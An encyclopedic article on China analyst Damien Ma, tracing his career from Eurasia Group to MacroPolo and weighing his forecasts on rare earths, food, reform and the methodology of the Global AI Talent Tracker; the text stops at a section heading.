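# Damien Ma: career and work as a China analyst

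## Education, first jobs and early journalism, to early 2013

Damien Ma analyses China's economy and politics. Since December 2025 he has directed Carnegie China, the Carnegie Endowment's research centre in Singapore. He previously worked in public relations, trade publishing and political risk analysis, and from 2017 to 2025 he ran MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago.

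Almost everything on record about Ma's early years comes from biographies that he or his employers wrote. The biographies agree on the outline but differ on details.

### Education

Ma's own CV, Bold.pro's *Damien Ma*, lists two bachelor's degrees from Boston University, an honours programme at Oxford that led to no degree, and a master's from the University of Michigan, but gives no subjects or years. The best source for those is a biography from Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, where Ma later taught, which survives in Coursalytics' *Damien Ma*. It lists a BA in international relations and a BS in journalism, both in 2004, and an MA in Asian Studies in 2006. The Atlantic's author page, *Damien Ma*, archived in late 2012, gives the same undergraduate subjects but describes the master's as being in China studies with a focus on Chinese politics. The two descriptions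 may well refer to the same degree.

The Atlantic page also lists a 2006 advanced certificate for international students from People's University in Beijing, which is not on the CV. Only the CV mentions the Oxford honours programme, though the Atlantic page lists Oxford among the places where Ma had lived, worked or studied. At Michigan he held two fellowships, one from the university's Center for Chinese Studies and one from FLAS, a US government scheme that pays for foreign-language study. The biographies describe him as fluent in Mandarin, and according to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, he also speaks some Shanghainese.

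### Public relations and trade publishing, 2005 to 2008

The first job on Ma's CV is communications editor at H-Line Ogilvy, a public relations firm in Beijing, from October 2005 to May 2006. He must have finished the master's and earned the Beijing certificate during or just after this job, but no biography explains the order. He edited press releases, wrote speeches and pitches, and dealt with Western reporters for clients. Several biographies confirm that he worked at the firm and describe its clients as ranging "from Ford to Microsoft". Only the CV lists specific projects: a Ford environmental awards ceremony, the opening of Louis Vuitton's flagship store in Beijing, and a co-written feature article in the state-run *China Daily* about the American charity Smile Train.

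In May 2006 Ma moved to Washington to work for the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that trade with or invest in China. The council's publications largely explain to members how new Chinese regulations will affect them. According to the CV, Ma "jointly managed" production of the *China Business Review*, a magazine published every two months, ran a weekly newsletter called *China Market Intelligence*, translated and edited news reports, and helped with visits by Chinese delegations. Sources differ on his role at the magazine. According to *Damien Ma*, a profile from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, he managed the magazine, while the Kellogg biography gives his title as manager and assistant editor. The CV's "jointly" is the more modest claim and probably the safer one. Only the CV lists the newsletter and the rest of his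 weekly work.

### Eurasia Group and the business of political risk

Ma joined Eurasia Group in May 2008 and stayed until March 2013, when he left for the Paulson Institute. The firm sells political risk analysis, which is research on how politics and policy may affect markets. His CV divides his output there into "analytical products, advisory, and bespoke consulting", the usual services of such firms. Clients receive regular written notes on a country, can question the analyst who wrote them, and can commission separate studies, such as whether a ministry is likely to approve an acquisition. Ma's clients were institutional investors, multinational companies and the US government. MacroPolo's staff page also lists the governments of Japan and Singapore.

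Political risk analysis borrows from scholarship and journalism but serves a different reader. If Beijing cuts the amount of a metal that Chinese firms may export, a reporter covers the announcement. A political scientist may spend three years studying why the central government struggles to enforce such rules in the provinces, then publish the evidence so that other scholars can check it. The risk analyst has to tell a fund that owns shares in a foreign mine, perhaps the same afternoon, whether the cut will last and how it will affect the price. These forecasts often rest on thin evidence and go to paying clients. Outsiders seldom see them, so nobody can compile a public record of how often the analyst was right. The articles Ma wrote on the side are the nearest substitute for such a record.

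At the firm, Ma covered energy and commodities, industrial policy (the state's efforts to favour chosen industries), elite politics, and relations between the United States and China. He also covered Mongolia, whose politics and mines matter to investors because so much of its mineral output goes to China. Before the change of leadership in 2012, he told China Economic Review that China still welcomed foreign companies that brought advanced technology but no longer needed foreign capital as much.

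The biographies differ on only one point of some importance, which is how far Ma created the China practice. The CV says he built and co-led a China and Asia research practice "from scratch", and the Carnegie Endowment's *Damien Ma* lists it among the ventures he built and led from the ground up. The San Diego profile says he "helped build" it. Among biographies from the Eurasia Group years, the Atlantic page describes him simply as an analyst in the Asia practice, and the bookseller InformIT's *Damien Ma* describes him as a senior analyst based in Washington. These accounts are all consistent with Ma having played a large part in building the team, but not with his deserving sole credit, and even the CV's "co-led" implies a partner.

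While at the firm, Ma also taught a graduate course on political risk at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies in Washington. The Kellogg biography dates the teaching to 2011–12, and InformIT's page, written when he was a senior analyst, is consistent with those dates. MacroPolo's staff page seems to place the course in his Business Council years, probably because of loose wording.

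### What the early articles argued

Ma began publishing in general magazines shortly before he joined Eurasia Group. His CV lists pieces for *Slate* on Chinese democracy (2008), for *BusinessWeek* on Google's dispute with Beijing and for *Forbes* on the Chinese reaction to the film *Avatar* (both 2010). From January 2010 to January 2013 he wrote a regular online column for *The Atlantic*. The column drew nearly half a million views, according to his CV, which is the only source for that figure.

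The earliest of the articles, The New Republic's *Fresh Heir*, appeared in March 2008, when few Americans had heard of Xi Jinping. China's legislature had just made Xi vice president and given Li Keqiang, the protégé of President Hu Jintao, the lesser post of executive vice premier. The article presented the two men as rivals to succeed Hu as president in about four years, and as politicians who could transform Chinese politics. It identified the right two men, since in November 2012 Xi took over the party and Li was in line to become premier, as ChinaFile's *The New Chinese Gang of Seven* recorded. It is more doubtful that Li was still a serious contender for the presidency in 2008, because the vote that prompted the article had already put Xi ahead.

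Ma covered the 2012 congress for *The Atlantic*. According to the summary line above one column, Xi's "affable, plainspoken demeanor" was the big story of the handover. Another column suggested looking to the generation after Hu for new ideas. Many observers at the time read Xi's manner as a hint of a looser politics. Five years later, ChinaFile's *The Red Emperor* described him as the most powerful Chinese leader since Mao Zedong, with an official ideology that carried his name. The headlines of Ma's columns did not go as far as predicting a looser politics, but the columns reflected the mood of 2012 better than they anticipated how Xi would rule.

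Ma's record on the railways is stronger. In early 2011 the government removed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, who had pushed through the high-speed network quickly and at great expense. In an Atlantic column that March, quoted in the blog post *A brief history of Chinese High Speed Rail* (2011), Ma described Liu as the outsized winner of the debate over fast trains, who had "thrown caution to the wind" and probably enriched himself and a network of clients. On 23 July two trains collided near Wenzhou. Ma's response, *Keeping high-speed rail on track*, which Dialogue Earth published on 10 August, argued that the government owed people an answer for the railway ministry's mismanagement and secrecy, and that the microblog Sina Weibo had made public anger impossible to hide. The angry public had conflated these failures with high-speed rail itself, but in Ma's view they did not mean China should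 give up its plans for faster trains.

Ma's argument was less obvious then than it looks now. China had 8,358 kilometres of high-speed line in operation, according to Dialogue Earth's *End of the high-speed myth?*, and another 13,000 under construction or planned, but Liu, the minister who had overseen the work, was in disgrace. Xiao, in *Conceiving Chinese Speed*, treats the criticism of those years as a sign of public distrust in the whole technocratic order, not just in one ministry. Later events supported Ma on both points. A court convicted Liu of bribery in 2013. The government lowered train speeds after the crash but kept building, and it brought back trains at 350 kilometres an hour in 2017. The network is now more than five times as long as it was in 2011.

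In a 2012 column, Ma warned that China risked becoming the "new U.S." in the Middle East as it bought more of the region's oil and the United States bought less. China's dependence on that oil did grow. Ten years later, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2022) expected Gulf oil to make up a still larger share of China's imports. It also identified the long tanker route through the Indian Ocean, the Strait of Malacca and the South China Sea as a weakness that pipelines from Russia and Central Asia could not soon remove. Ma's comparison holds up less well on military involvement, because China took on America's exposure to the region but nothing like its military role there.

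### Rare earths, the fullest test

*China Digs It* (2012), written for *Foreign Affairs*, is the most developed of Ma's early pieces. It covers the rare earths, 17 metallic elements used in batteries, magnets, lighting and electronics. In September 2010 Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain in disputed waters, and Beijing allegedly held back rare-earth shipments in response. Ma thought the reports were murky, but that whether they were true hardly mattered, because the scare alone had shown the world how much it relied on one supplier. In 2009 China mined 129,000 of the 132,000 tons produced worldwide, though it held only about a third of known reserves. The United States had led the industry until tighter environmental rules in California raised costs and the main American mine shut.

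Ma had visited Baotou, the Inner Mongolian city that produced about half of China's rare earths, in 2010. The article explains the policy from Beijing's side. Officials felt that China was, as a saying had it, selling gold at the price of radishes while foreigners profited from the finished goods. The industry ministry's 2009 plan capped exports at 35,000 tons a year and set production at 120,000 to 150,000 tons. That would leave roughly 100,000 tons for Chinese makers of lighting, computers and electric-vehicle batteries, up from about 70,000 in 2008. The ministry wanted these manufacturers to have 70 percent of the world market. Limiting exports would also raise prices abroad.

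Ma expected the plan to backfire. Abroad, higher prices would make rival mines profitable again. The Australian company Lynas was developing a mine meant to yield 22,000 tons a year, and the American company Molycorp was reopening the one in California and talked of producing 40,000. China would become "just one of many global suppliers" and have less leverage than before. At home, higher prices would reward the thousands of small and illegal miners whom Beijing was trying to close, and local officials would protect them. By some estimates, up to a third of China's rare earth exports were already illegal. Some small Chinese lighting firms, which belonged to the industries the policy was supposed to help, had even stopped production because they could no longer afford the material.

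Ma's forecast looked exactly right for several years. In January 2014, Sternberg (2014) mocked the earlier alarm in a *Wall Street Journal* piece, *How the Great Rare-Earth Metals Crisis Vanished*. Ma returned to the subject around 2021 in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Elusive Bid for Pricing Power on Rare Earths*. The price spike had been short, Chinese exports had risen again by 2014, and China's share of world production had dropped to just under 60 percent. Market forces and smuggling were partly responsible, but so was a World Trade Organization case that the United States, Japan and the European Union brought in 2012. *China Digs It* does not discuss the case, but UnHerd recounts that China gave up its quotas after losing it. Cheaper rare earths did not help every rival, and Molycorp, one of the two companies Ma's forecast relied on, went bankrupt in 2015.

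In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By UnHerd's account, its share of production had fallen well below its old peak, to about 70 percent, yet its power over buyers had never mattered more to the world economy. Ma's forecast about mining had come true, but his conclusion about leverage had not. The difference is due to processing, since ore is of little use until someone separates and refines it. Sternberg had noted, in the same column that declared the crisis over, that China was the only country doing so. The 2012 article measures China's strength almost entirely in tons mined. Ma's later piece partly corrects this by describing a shift in Beijing's focus from the price of what was in the ground to refining and magnets, and it cites a visit by Xi to a magnet maker as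 a sign of the change.

Ma was also too sceptical in the article about the industries that the quotas were meant to help. Chinese firms later took more than 70 percent of the world market in electric-vehicle batteries, though cheap rare earths had little to do with it. Quillette's *The Rare Earth Wars* (2025) makes much the same argument about new mines as Ma did thirteen years earlier, pointing to deposits in Greenland, Brazil, Tanzania and Australia and predicting that Beijing's advantage will soon disappear.

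## The book on scarcity and the essays on reform, 2013 to 2016

In March 2013 Ma became a fellow at the Paulson Institute, an independent centre at the University of Chicago that works on relations between the United States and China, chiefly in economics and the environment. Henry Paulson, a former US Treasury Secretary and head of Goldman Sachs, founded it in 2011. According to a 2013 biography in O'Reilly's *About the Authors*, Ma worked on investment and policy programmes as well as research. According to his CV, he also advised American state governments on Chinese direct investment. The CV lists him as founder and managing director of MacroPolo for all his years at the institute, but that think tank did not open until 2017.

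He often wrote with the institute's vice chairman, Evan Feigenbaum, a former State Department official. Feigenbaum had earlier headed the Asia practice group at Eurasia Group, where Ma co-led the China research, possibly with him.

From January 2015 Ma taught at the Kellogg School of Management. His course covered China's market, business and political economy, and every year he took MBA students to China to meet companies. He also edited *The Economics of Air Pollution in China*, in which the Chinese economist Ma Jun argued that cutting smog need not slow growth and could help reform the economy.

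### The argument about scarcity

Ma and the economist William Adams published *In Line Behind a Billion People* in August 2013, five months after Ma joined the institute, so much of the work on it must date from his Eurasia Group years.

Ma and Adams thought scarcity mattered more to China's future than the question most people were debating at the time, whether fast growth would continue or end in a crash. In the book's introduction, which ChinaFile published as *Stark Choices for China's Leaders*, they wrote that China would almost certainly become the world's largest economy, and they expected this to happen under Xi Jinping. Because China had four times the population of the United States, they thought this would be unsurprising and a weaker sign of its strength than people assumed. They expected scarcity to matter more because people who grow richer eat more meat, expect better hospitals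 and want honest officials, and China was short of everything needed to meet those demands.

The book's thesis, as stated in the introduction, is that China's rise would constrain the country as much as it empowered it. The publisher's description instead presents growth as constraining China "rather than" empowering it.

Ma and Adams arrange nine chapters in three parts, from the most tangible shortages to the least. The part on economic scarcity covers resources, food and labour. China has very little farmland and water per person, yet it had built its growth on heavy use of materials. Ma and Adams call the years after 2000 the "Panda Boom" because pandas eat 10 to 15 percent of their body weight in bamboo every day. They expected consumers to keep up the pressure on resources even if heavy industry slowed, because hundreds of millions of people wanted to live as Americans did.

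The chapter on food best shows how the argument works. Its opening, O'Reilly's *Food*, counts feeding the population among the government's greatest achievements, and recalls young Chinese describing grandparents who stayed loyal to a state that had filled their stomachs. But the official idea of "food security" leaves out animal feed. China produced nearly all of its own meat but not the feed for the animals. It was one of the largest soybean producers until 1996, but output then languished while consumption grew to five times what Chinese farmers could supply. More meat therefore meant more imported soy, and the chapter predicts that world food prices will rise "inexorably" and governments will blame one another.

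In *Appetite for Destruction*, Ma and Adams (2013) made the same case to readers of *Foreign Policy*. They opened with two deals from that summer and autumn: a mining company's investment of nearly $3 billion in Canadian potash for fertiliser, and a Chinese firm's purchase of the American pork producer Smithfield. In the subtitle, the magazine warned that feeding China "could leave the rest of the world hungry". *Global Food Security* (2014), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, cited the article as an example of a misguided narrative about a Chinese threat to the world's food.

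Ma and Adams were right about the imports. By 2015 China was the world's largest food importer, according to Bulloch's *China's Food Imports* (2015). The government had by then also partly abandoned the old definition. Choices' *China's Growing Participation in Agricultural Markets* describes a 2013 food strategy in which the government accepted that foreign supplies were necessary but sought to limit them. The critics were closer to the truth about prices. World food prices fell by more than a fifth between 2013 and 2016, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were major causes of the jump in 2021 and 2022.

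### Homes, hospitals and school places

The second part, on social scarcity, covers welfare, education and housing, where policy creates much of the shortage. Hospitals were so corrupt and expensive that patients had stabbed staff, and the pension system lacked money for a rapidly ageing population. Good schools and universities favoured families with an urban *hukou*, the household registration that ties a person's right to public services to a place. This system had once kept city people content at the expense of farmers in the villages, but it became a source of unrest after the farmers moved to the cities and could compare their lives with their neighbours'.

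O'Reilly's *Housing*, the start of that chapter, uses incentives to explain why housing was scarce in a country known for empty new towns. Savers bought flats because the state held back the financial sector, leaving them few good places to put their money. Local governments relied partly on the fees that developers paid for land, so they had a strong reason to release it slowly and keep prices high. These pressures added to those from urbanisation and rising incomes. Ma and Adams thought the lack of affordable flats was a more pressing matter for ordinary families in large cities than the property crash that preoccupied foreigners.

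The housing market crashed anyway. Developers who had borrowed too much began to run out of money in 2020 and, according to Anthropology News, left hundreds of apartment buildings unfinished after selling most of the flats in advance. Some buyers moved into the bare concrete flats, including migrant families who had put their life savings into a first home in the city. Sales of new property, measured by floor area, have since fallen to about half their 2021 level. Flats in the best districts of Beijing and Shanghai are still expensive, but most of the country now has a surplus of housing instead of a shortage.

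The chapter nonetheless explained why a crash would be so painful. Households had put their savings into flats and local governments had built their budgets on land, so both lost heavily when prices fell. A reader's review of *匱乏*, the Chinese edition, reports that the authors favoured a national property tax to replace the income from land sales, but warned that taxpayers might then demand a say in how the government spends the money. Beijing planned a wider trial of the tax in 2021 and shelved it the next year.

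### Political scarcity

The last part covers ideology, values and freedom. According to Ma and Adams, the Communist Party no longer believed in communism and had found nothing to replace it. Their example is the 2011 civil service exam, in which candidates had to explain the "Yellow River Spirit", a phrase that meant basically nothing. The chapter on values describes a similar emptiness in private life, and the people who had turned to religion and come into conflict with the government.

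Ma and Adams began the chapter on freedom by conceding that Chinese people could choose their jobs, spouses, homes and entertainment more freely than ever before. Political freedoms remained scarce because the state treated them as a threat to stability. Ma and Adams expected pressure to build as the middle class, once its wealth was secure, turned its attention to its rights and used social media to amplify its complaints. The government would have to respond credibly or lose its most important constituency. According to the table of contents, the chapter also covers the state's stability apparatus, the spread of microblogs and the public demand for data on PM2.5, the fine particles in smog.

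Fine-particle pollution in Beijing has fallen by about two-thirds since 2013, but speech became less free almost as soon as the book was out. In September 2013 the highest court ruled that a defamatory post could bring a prison sentence once others had shared it 500 times. People protested in the streets against pandemic lockdowns in November 2022, and the government dropped the lockdowns within weeks but conceded nothing on the right to protest. Ma and Adams underestimated how far a state could satisfy material demands while suppressing political ones.

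"Scarcity" is also a looser idea in this part than in the others. Shortages of water or hospital beds can be measured, but a shortage of values has no queue or price to measure it by, and the word mostly serves to link this part to the rest of the book.

### How readers received it

Elizabeth Economy, a leading scholar of Chinese politics, reviewed the book on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations. She found it readable and entertaining, and thought it better than any other she had read at resolving the puzzles in foreign accounts of China. One puzzle was how prices could soar while "ghost cities" multiplied. The explanation was that a lot of people want to live in Shanghai but nobody wants to live in Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia. She also wrote that specialists would recognise some of the examples, and that the authors did not answer their closing question about what kind of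 power China will be.

The publisher's advance praise included a warm endorsement from James Fallows of *The Atlantic*, a magazine Ma had also written for. Readers on the Goodreads page for *匱乏* were more critical. One wrote in 2015 that the book lacked depth and contained almost nothing new for a regular follower of the news, though he recommended it to beginners. Another said some members of a Shanghai book club had found the authors too junior, the book too critical of China and the political chapters badly written, but he disagreed and admired the amount of data. A third objected that the passages on marriage were written from men's point of view and ignored the pressure on Chinese women to marry and have children.

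These complaints are compatible with Economy's praise. Ma and Adams wrote a synthesis for people in business and government, and it is more original in its arrangement than in its research.

### The largest economy in the world

The publisher predicted in its description of the book that China would have the world's largest economy "within a decade", or by 2023. Whether it did depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. At market exchange rates, China's GDP was about half that of the United States in 2012. It rose to roughly three-quarters in 2021, fell to about two-thirds in 2023, and is now slightly below that. By purchasing power parity, which adjusts for generally lower prices in China, the International Monetary Fund ranked China first as early as 2014. Later revisions of the price data move the date by a few years, but on this measure China's economy is now about 30 percent larger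 than that of the United States.

The forecast failed when measured by GDP at market exchange rates, which is the fairer test because the authors use that measure themselves. Their introduction uses it to put China's GDP at $8.3 trillion in 2012 and to rank China against Japan.

Its failure matters less to the thesis than it might seem, since Ma and Adams wanted readers to care less about the ranking. Their belief that keeping up growth would become less of a concern has held up worse. Growth has been a constant worry in Beijing since the property crash because China has too little demand and too much supply, a problem that a book about scarcity was badly placed to anticipate. In the China Leadership Monitor, the political scientist Ling Chen describes how growth targets and pressure to reduce debt pushed local governments to invest in the industries the state favours, so that firms produced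 too much and earned too little. Factory prices fell for more than three years from late 2022. Even school places have become plentiful for the youngest children, because births have dropped so far that tens of thousands of kindergartens have closed.

Several shortages did last. China still depends on imported soy and oil, its north is still short of water, and families still compete for the few places at the best universities. Pensions are under more strain than in 2013, and in 2025 the government began to raise the retirement age.

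The introduction also predicted that domestic pressures would make China a "very reluctant economic superpower". Within weeks of publication, Xi launched the Belt and Road programme to build infrastructure abroad. By 2016 Ma was describing Xi as determined to give China a bigger role in the world.

### Workers as a reason for reform

In his essays of these years, Ma asked whether the government would make the changes that the book called for. *China's Reform Imperative* (Feigenbaum and Ma, 2014) collects three that the two wrote together for *Foreign Affairs*. The first, from April 2013, was cautiously hopeful. Its model was the late 1990s, when Premier Zhu Rongji laid off millions of state workers and prepared China to join the World Trade Organization. Feigenbaum and Ma argued that these reforms had been possible because the government had lost credibility at home, the Asian financial crisis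 had exposed the economy to danger from abroad, and the leaders were tough enough to act. They saw all three conditions again in 2013.

A rule drawn from one episode is not a strong basis for a forecast. The evidence on leadership was especially thin, since it consisted largely of statements by Xi and Li Keqiang, who was by then premier. Li had mentioned reform nearly two dozen times at his first press conference. The authors acknowledged that turning words into action would be harder.

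*Where Have All the Workers Gone?*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2013, condenses the book's chapter on labour. Tens of millions of migrant workers lost their jobs in the winter of 2008–09, and many observers expected unrest, but by early 2010 there were more vacancies than jobseekers. The government's stimulus had created work, but the essay's main explanation is that everyone had overestimated the number of people available. Many factories hired only Han Chinese women under 25, so the millions of older villagers whom economists counted as spare labour were not really candidates. The number of young people who went on to college instead of to work also rose, from 2.2 million in 2000 to 6.6 million in 2010.

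Workers gained bargaining power as a result. Strikes at foreign-owned factories in 2010 ended only with double-digit pay rises, and average wages grew faster than GDP in 2011 and 2012. In 2011, new graduates' average starting pay was below the average migrant's pay. Slower growth would make it harder for China to outgrow bad loans and bad policy, as it had before, and might push the government to renew reform to keep foreign investors. The essay names an independent labour movement as the development with the most revolutionary potential.

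The demographic part has held up. Yuan (2013), in *Demographics on the Flip Side*, had already reported that the working-age population was shrinking. At the end of 2024, China had about 858 million people aged 16 to 59, well below the peak of the early 2010s. *The Reserve Army of Labor in China's Economy, 1991–2015*, a Marxist study, disputed that this amounted to a shortage. It found that industry and services had never absorbed all the workers who left the land, and that the reserve of surplus labour was still massive. The surplus of graduates did grow. Official youth unemployment passed 21 percent in June 2023, after which the statistics office stopped publishing the figure for several months. No independent labour movement has emerged.

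### The plenum and the retreat of the state

In November 2013 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, the third full meeting of its five-year term. Expectations were high because Deng Xiaoping had begun China's market reforms at a third plenum in 1978. In *After the Plenum*, Feigenbaum and Ma (2013) recount how share prices fell when the party released a vague first communiqué and recovered when it published a 60-point programme days later. In an important change of wording, the programme gave the market a "decisive" role in allocating resources instead of its previous "basic" one.

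The two authors regarded this as a real commitment, but argued that the market could decide only if the state withdrew. Li had declared war on the "vested interests" that opposed reform, but the authors considered the state the biggest of these. It would have to regulate the economy instead of competing in it. Prices offered a practical test, because officials still controlled or influenced the exchange rate, interest rates and the cost of energy. The plenum had also promised farmers more rights over their land, and had told state-owned companies to pay 30 percent of their profits to the government by 2020, with the extra money going to welfare.

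Feigenbaum and Ma thought competition could discipline state companies without privatisation, which they did not expect. They pointed out that Norway's state-owned Statoil behaved like a private business, while the nominally private Huawei behaved more like a state champion. They ended by advising readers to "bet long on reforms over the next decade".

Some of the detailed predictions came true. The central bank introduced deposit insurance in 2015 and removed the last formal ceiling on deposit rates that October. But the bet as a whole went badly. In July 2015, after Shanghai share prices fell 19 percent, the government suspended trading in much of the market and made state-owned brokers promise to buy shares. In ChinaFile's *Making Sense of China's Market Mess* (2015), the economist Arthur Kroeber asked what had happened to the decisive role of the market. Feigenbaum returned to the essay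 in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2018) and judged the reforms by the condition it had set. He wrote that the state had advanced in many areas, with larger state companies and stronger party committees inside them. *China's 2024 Third Plenum* (2024), published by the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, similarly found that the party had failed to carry out much of the programme in full.

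Ma had noticed the change of direction well before then. In a World Politics Review essay published in November 2016, he asked whether Xi could turn from "disrupter-in-chief" to "reformer-in-chief". He no longer treated "decisive" as a promise to liberalise. He wrote that the party saw the market as a tool for making China powerful and was tightening its hold on the largest state companies. Xi seemed to want two economies side by side, a state sector run by honest party managers and a private sector subject to competition. Ma doubted that this would be efficient. Total debt was approaching 300 percent of GDP, much of it owed by state firms in old industries such as steel, and a growth target of at least 6.5 percent a year left little room to reduce it.

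Ma still made a case for cautious optimism. Xi had focused on the party in his first term, and by 2015 the anti-corruption campaign had disciplined 336,000 officials. Ma argued that reform was a political problem, so a leader who had crushed his opponents might use his power as Deng had, to hold the party together behind painful economic changes. He contrasted this with the pessimists' view that the rest of Xi's rule would resemble its start, with more state intervention and politics always taking priority over economics.

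The bears were closer to being right. In 2018 Xi removed the limit on presidential terms, and from late 2020 the government cracked down on private technology and tutoring companies. Ma's mistake was the comparison with Deng. He had shown that Xi wanted a stronger party in command of the economy, and Xi's power allowed him to build one.

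## MacroPolo and the Global AI Talent Tracker, 2017 to 2024

The Paulson Institute already ran a small think tank while Ma was writing about reform, and his World Politics Review biography lists him as the think tank's associate director. On 29 June 2017, Feigenbaum wrote to fellow China specialists to announce MacroPolo, a "digital platform" on which the think tank would publish. The think tank later took the same name.

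In the letter announcing MacroPolo, Feigenbaum listed a team of seven alphabetically and without titles: Annie Cantara, Feigenbaum, Damien Ma, Joy Dantong Ma, Dinny McMahon, Matt Sheehan and Houze Song. It is unclear from the letter who founded MacroPolo, and biographies of Damien Ma differ. He "co-founded" it according to an earlier MacroPolo staff page, and the publisher of a book he edited in 2020 also calls him a co-founder. He is the "founder" on MacroPolo's later staff page and in his CV. The role began in 2017 according to a biography from the research firm Gavekal, but in 2013 according to his CV. "Co-founder" is better supported because Feigenbaum wrote the announcement and the biographies closest to the launch use that word.

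### Databases in place of long papers

MacroPolo's staff thought readers already had too much to read, and its about page named "content abundance" as the problem MacroPolo wanted to solve. Think tanks usually publish reports, but MacroPolo put its research into searchable databases, maps and charts that busy officials and investors could use without reading a long report. The site was free, though MacroPolo also offered advice from its experts in some areas. Unlike Ma's private research at Eurasia Group, MacroPolo's databases let anyone check the evidence and dispute the conclusions.

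Two products were ready at the launch. One, ReformPedia, tracked the Third Plenum reforms of 2013, which Feigenbaum said Beijing had promised but not yet delivered. Readers could follow each area of reform on a timeline, open the related policy documents in Chinese or English, and read a monthly assessment of whether the measures were working. The team planned to update the timeline until 2020, the official deadline for the reforms.

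The FDI (foreign direct investment) Gateway served two groups that knew little about each other. Small private Chinese companies could compare American states by industry, labour conditions and business costs. American states and firms could search a list of possible Chinese investors, all of which had passed what the team called a "Minimum Level of Vetting". The timing was poor, because Chinese investment in the United States had peaked in 2016, and it collapsed within two years as both governments tightened their controls.

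Ma directed the think tank, and his CV lists a manager's duties: products, marketing, distribution, running the team and retaining good staff. He also managed the institute's headquarters and dealt with American and Chinese officials. A separate creative team under Annie Inacker designed and built the products, and she worked with him on creative strategy. His role was closer to a magazine editor's than a researcher's, which matters when crediting the work.

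MacroPolo still published long essays. Ma's *China's Economic Arrival* (2020) collects eight of them, with his own introduction and conclusion. The subjects include protectionism in the province of Liaoning, China's slow and cheap way of dealing with bad loans, propaganda under Xi Jinping, and the fortunes of Qualcomm and Boeing in China. According to the publisher's description, no essay focuses on national security or geopolitics, although one chapter is about why China's "revisionism" is a harder problem than Washington thinks. Another chapter is about who would lose if the United States restricted visas for Chinese students. Four months later, MacroPolo's best-known product provided data on that question.

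### The idea of counting researchers

In *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*, a 2024 episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, Ma explained how the Global AI Talent Tracker began. His team had asked what a country needs to build an AI industry and settled on computing power, data and highly trained people. He said nobody had really looked at the people.

This was an exaggeration. *The Talent*, part of MacroPolo's earlier project on Chinese AI, had criticised existing maps of the world's AI talent because most of them showed a single moment and counted people without regard to skill. *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, pointed out that previous studies had traced researchers through conference papers. MacroPolo added a larger and more careful count, presented so that people outside the field could follow it.

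MacroPolo's earlier *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) used smaller samples, drawn from the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading annual conference on AI research. Ten of the 113 authors chosen to give talks were born in China, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one. For the much larger group whose papers NeurIPS had accepted without a talk, the staff traced the careers of 69 people picked at random from the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames. They estimated that about a quarter of all authors in the larger group came from China. Of the Chinese researchers who had done graduate study in the United States, 78 percent had stayed at American institutions, but that figure was based on 14 people and had a stated margin of error of 22 percentage points either way.

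Two months later, Joy Dantong Ma extended the count to cover a decade in MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019). The number of authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees had grown from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018. She estimated that about three-quarters of these authors from across the decade were working outside China by 2019, mostly in the United States.

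### How the tracker works

Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee wrote the first full edition, which the Paulson Institute released on 9 June 2020 (Paulson Institute, 2020). Speaking for the think tank in the announcement, Ma said that policy decisions needed sound data.

Sheehan and Banerjee randomly selected 175 of the 1,428 papers that NeurIPS had accepted for its December 2019 meeting and used the papers' authors as their sample. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the sample size as 675, while the note under a New York Times chart, reposted in the American Security Council Foundation's *A US Secret Weapon in AI*, gives it as 671.

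They then recorded three places for each author: the country of the undergraduate degree, the country of graduate school, and the current place of work or study. Comparing the three shows where researchers start out, where they go and how many stay. Someone with a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a doctorate from Stanford and a job at Google in California would count as a researcher of Chinese origin who trained in the United States and stayed. Some figures were based on the country where a researcher lived, and others on the country where the employer had its headquarters. If the same person moved to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, she would count as working in China on the first measure and at an American institution on the second.

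MacroPolo chose NeurIPS because many people in the industry considered it the top conference in the field, it focused on the neural networks behind most recent advances, and it rejected nearly four in five papers. *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the study's main essay, defines anyone who wrote an accepted paper as "top-tier", meaning roughly in the best 20 percent. MacroPolo focused on this group because it expected them to lead new research and to apply AI to the hardest practical problems.

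The 20 percent figure is less exact than it sounds. NeurIPS accepted 21.6 percent of the papers submitted in 2019, but this doesn't identify the best fifth of everyone who works on AI, because many capable engineers never submit anything. Acceptance is also an unreliable mark of quality. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues noted on the conference's blog that experiments had found significant disagreement between reviewers, including at NeurIPS 2021. According to *Conference Paper Choices Under Fire*, another article in The Batch, the chairs of the 2014 conference compared reviewers' scores with later citations and found little connection among the papers they had accepted.

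Luck in reviewing does not by itself favour any country, so it weakens the label "top-tier" more than the comparison between China and the United States. It is a bigger problem for the tracker's smaller "elite" category, which treats authors chosen to give talks at NeurIPS as the top 2 percent. The 2014 result suggests that reviewers are bad at ranking accepted papers in this way.

Relying on a single conference also leaves out some research. *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post about the tracker, argued that conference papers probably miss a lot of first-rate work inside Chinese technology companies, especially on building large-scale systems. Tsinghua and Peking universities were the only Chinese institutions in the tracker's top 25. The objection now applies to American companies too, because several leading ones publish far less about their best models than they did in 2019, when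 MacroPolo justified its method partly by the openness of AI research. Ma conceded on Odd Lots that "we don't pretend that this is comprehensive".

The undergraduate degree is a practical stand-in for origin because researchers usually list their degrees publicly but seldom their citizenship. But a student who left Shanghai at 17 for a bachelor's degree at Berkeley counts as American. MacroPolo had admitted in 2019 that the proxy was imperfect and might slightly understate the Chinese share. The 2020 essay, however, described people working outside the country of their first degree as "immigrants or foreign nationals", although some of them were neither.

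### The results of 2020

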